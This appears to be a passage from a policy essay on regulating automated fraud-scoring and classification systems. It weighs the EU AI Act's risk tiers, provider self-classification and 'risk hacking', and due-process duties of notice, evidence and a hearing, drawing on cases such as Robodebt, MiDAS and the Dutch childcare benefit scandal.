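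Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that protecting a classifier against gaming increases the burden on people who deserved to pass, and that this burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups.

Secrecy doesn't necessarily stop people from gaming a rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) models people who cannot see the rule and try to infer it from what happened to others. Under some conditions, the institution makes more mistakes than if it had published the rule, because people adapt to a wrong guess while the institution expects them to adapt to the actual rule. These mathematical models simplify how people behave, so they cannot predict what would happen at a particular bank, but they do show that the claim that disclosure helps cheats needs evidence in each case.

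How much disclosing an indicator helps a cheat depends on how easily they can change it. A cheat who learns that the score depends on how often they email the city will change how often they do so. Disclosing indicators such as age or date of first registration in the country gives a cheat almost nothing, because nobody can easily change them, and these indicators most need outside scrutiny for discrimination. Disclosure can also lead to changes the office wants, such as claimants starting to report their earnings once they learn that unreported earnings raise the score.

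Most of the duties in question don't involve publication anyway, because a provider can show its tests and documentation to a regulator alone.

### Certainty, and who does the classifying

Open criteria such as "cannot reasonably opt out" would be less certain than a closed list, and small vendors would not know whether their systems were covered until a court ruled, perhaps years later.

Cabral disputes that lists are more certain. A company with a long development cycle can run a test today and get an answer that will probably still hold at launch, whereas legislators can amend a list in the meantime, as they did when general-purpose AI models caused alarm during the negotiations. The list isn't very easy to read either. The European Commission's draft explanation of Annex III runs to almost 150 pages and still leaves doubt about a score for existing welfare recipients. But the draft settles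 most cases with an example, and a test would need the same body of examples to be as usable.

The more serious objection to criteria is that providers apply them to their own products. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever way of measuring risk gives the lowest tier. For example, a provider might collect little data, observe no harm and report zero probability of harm.

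If the payslip program's vendor tests it on 300 genuine payslips and it accepts them all, the vendor can report that it found no false positives. But a program that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine payslips would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out an error rate that would turn away 100 honest people in every 10,000. A cautious regulator would make the vendor report the highest rate the data allow, here 1%, until it tests more. Gasiola and colleagues discuss deliberately overestimating risk in this way as one option, and they recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

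Cabral has three replies to the worry about self-classification. First, the presumption for listed uses would keep protection from falling below its present level. Second, enforcement and cooperation with providers would limit abuse. Third, providers who conclude from a closed list that they have no obligations have no reason to reduce the risk, whereas a test might encourage a borderline provider to add safeguards to stay out of the tier. The third reply is a good one, and the vendor who forbids suspension at the point of flagging would be an example. The second is weaker, since a provider can mislead its regulator, as the Dutch tax administration did.

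### Duties attached to the accusation

The alternative is to regulate what operators do to people, whatever tier the software is in. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made the case for this in *Technological Due Process* (2008), long before any AI law. Her examples were mostly rule-based government systems. In Colorado, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the software that decided public benefits. They in effect changed the law without a vote or consultation, and the people affected could not see the change.

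Citron argued that such systems undermine the usual protections because they decide individual cases and make general policy at the same time, without the safeguards of either. She proposed remedies that do not depend on whether the program learns, including an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each decision, training for officials about people's tendency to trust computers, and a requirement that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the software's output.

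In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, and set out three factors to weigh: the person's interest, the risk of a mistake together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. For a fraud flag, the risk of a mistake is largely the share of flagged people who are innocent, so the Mathews test takes into account a figure that the tier schemes leave out.

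In the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, Congress set detailed rules for certain comparisons of federal records with other records to check benefit claims. An agency may not cut or stop someone's benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it. If the information concerns income, verification includes confirming when the person actually had it.

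Robodebt and MiDAS both averaged income over longer periods and failed to verify the results. A duty to verify would have required an Australian official to get payslips or bank records before demanding money, whatever an AI law said about the software. The American statute probably would not have helped in Michigan, because the state compared its own claims with wages that employers reported, and no federal records seem to have been involved.

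The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an adverse measure is taken against them, but that right only binds the EU's own institutions. EU courts apply a similar principle to national authorities when they carry out EU law, but most welfare rules are not EU law. The principle does not cover banks, insurers or platforms.

A general duty would have three parts. The operator would have to tell the person what it accuses them of, show the evidence, and hear them before imposing a penalty. Here is how it would have worked in the cases:

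| Case | Effect of notice, evidence and a hearing first |
| --- | --- |
| Robodebt, MiDAS | Would have stopped most false demands, if the operator had to verify income by period |
| Payslip check | The employer could have confirmed the payslip before the refusal |
| Insurance claims check | The hospital could have confirmed the operation |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Would have kept payments going, but not prevented recovery of the whole sum for a real mistake |
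| Account ban | The user would have learned which post was at fault, though a reviewer might still have been wrong |
| Rotterdam, Smart Check | Little effect, because an investigation is not yet a penalty |

The last row shows the main gap. A score can send someone to investigators every year, and the investigators can clear them every time, without that person ever receiving an accusation to answer. Lawmakers could treat the selection itself as an adverse measure, as the Dutch court in the SyRI case came close to doing, but a hearing before each investigation would warn people who are cheating and burden everyone else. Testing these systems for accuracy and bias before deployment protects people better, and Annex III probably covers these systems.

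If a platform has good evidence that an account is sharing images of child abuse, it should not leave the account open while it arranges a hearing. Its duty would be to block access at once and hear the user within days, with both sides able to see the disputed post. That would have served the users Instagram banned better than an appeal in which they did not know what they were appealing against.

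Hearings are useful partly because they are expensive. The welfare system in the earlier example flagged 11,400 people, 9,800 of them honest. At two hours a case, hearing them all would take 22,800 hours, or about 14 officials working for a year. If the developers cut the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged from 10% to 1.6%, there would be about 3,200 cases, which four officials could handle. The operator would then have a financial reason to reduce false positives, which it lacks now, without any regulator setting a threshold.

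The duty would still need a lower limit, so that sending an email to a junk folder doesn't require a hearing. Setting that limit raises the questions about dependence and reversibility again. But the operator would answer them when imposing the penalty, knowing that it is about to stop someone's income or close an account, rather than the vendor answering them two years earlier from a product description. The answers would also be easier to check, because a court can more readily see whether someone lost their rent money than whether a vendor's intended purpose matched an entry in an annex.

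Patterns are hard to see in individual hearings, though. Michigan kept accusing people while losing most of its appeals, and a claimant at a hearing cannot show that the software flags foreigners twice as often as citizens. Citron argued that courts weighing the cost of a hearing should count the benefit to later cases, because one successful challenge to a program can correct the error in all of them. This works only if the operator has to act on what it learns. A rule that made operators report the share of accusations they withdraw, and pause the software when that share passes a set level, would have stopped MiDAS within months.
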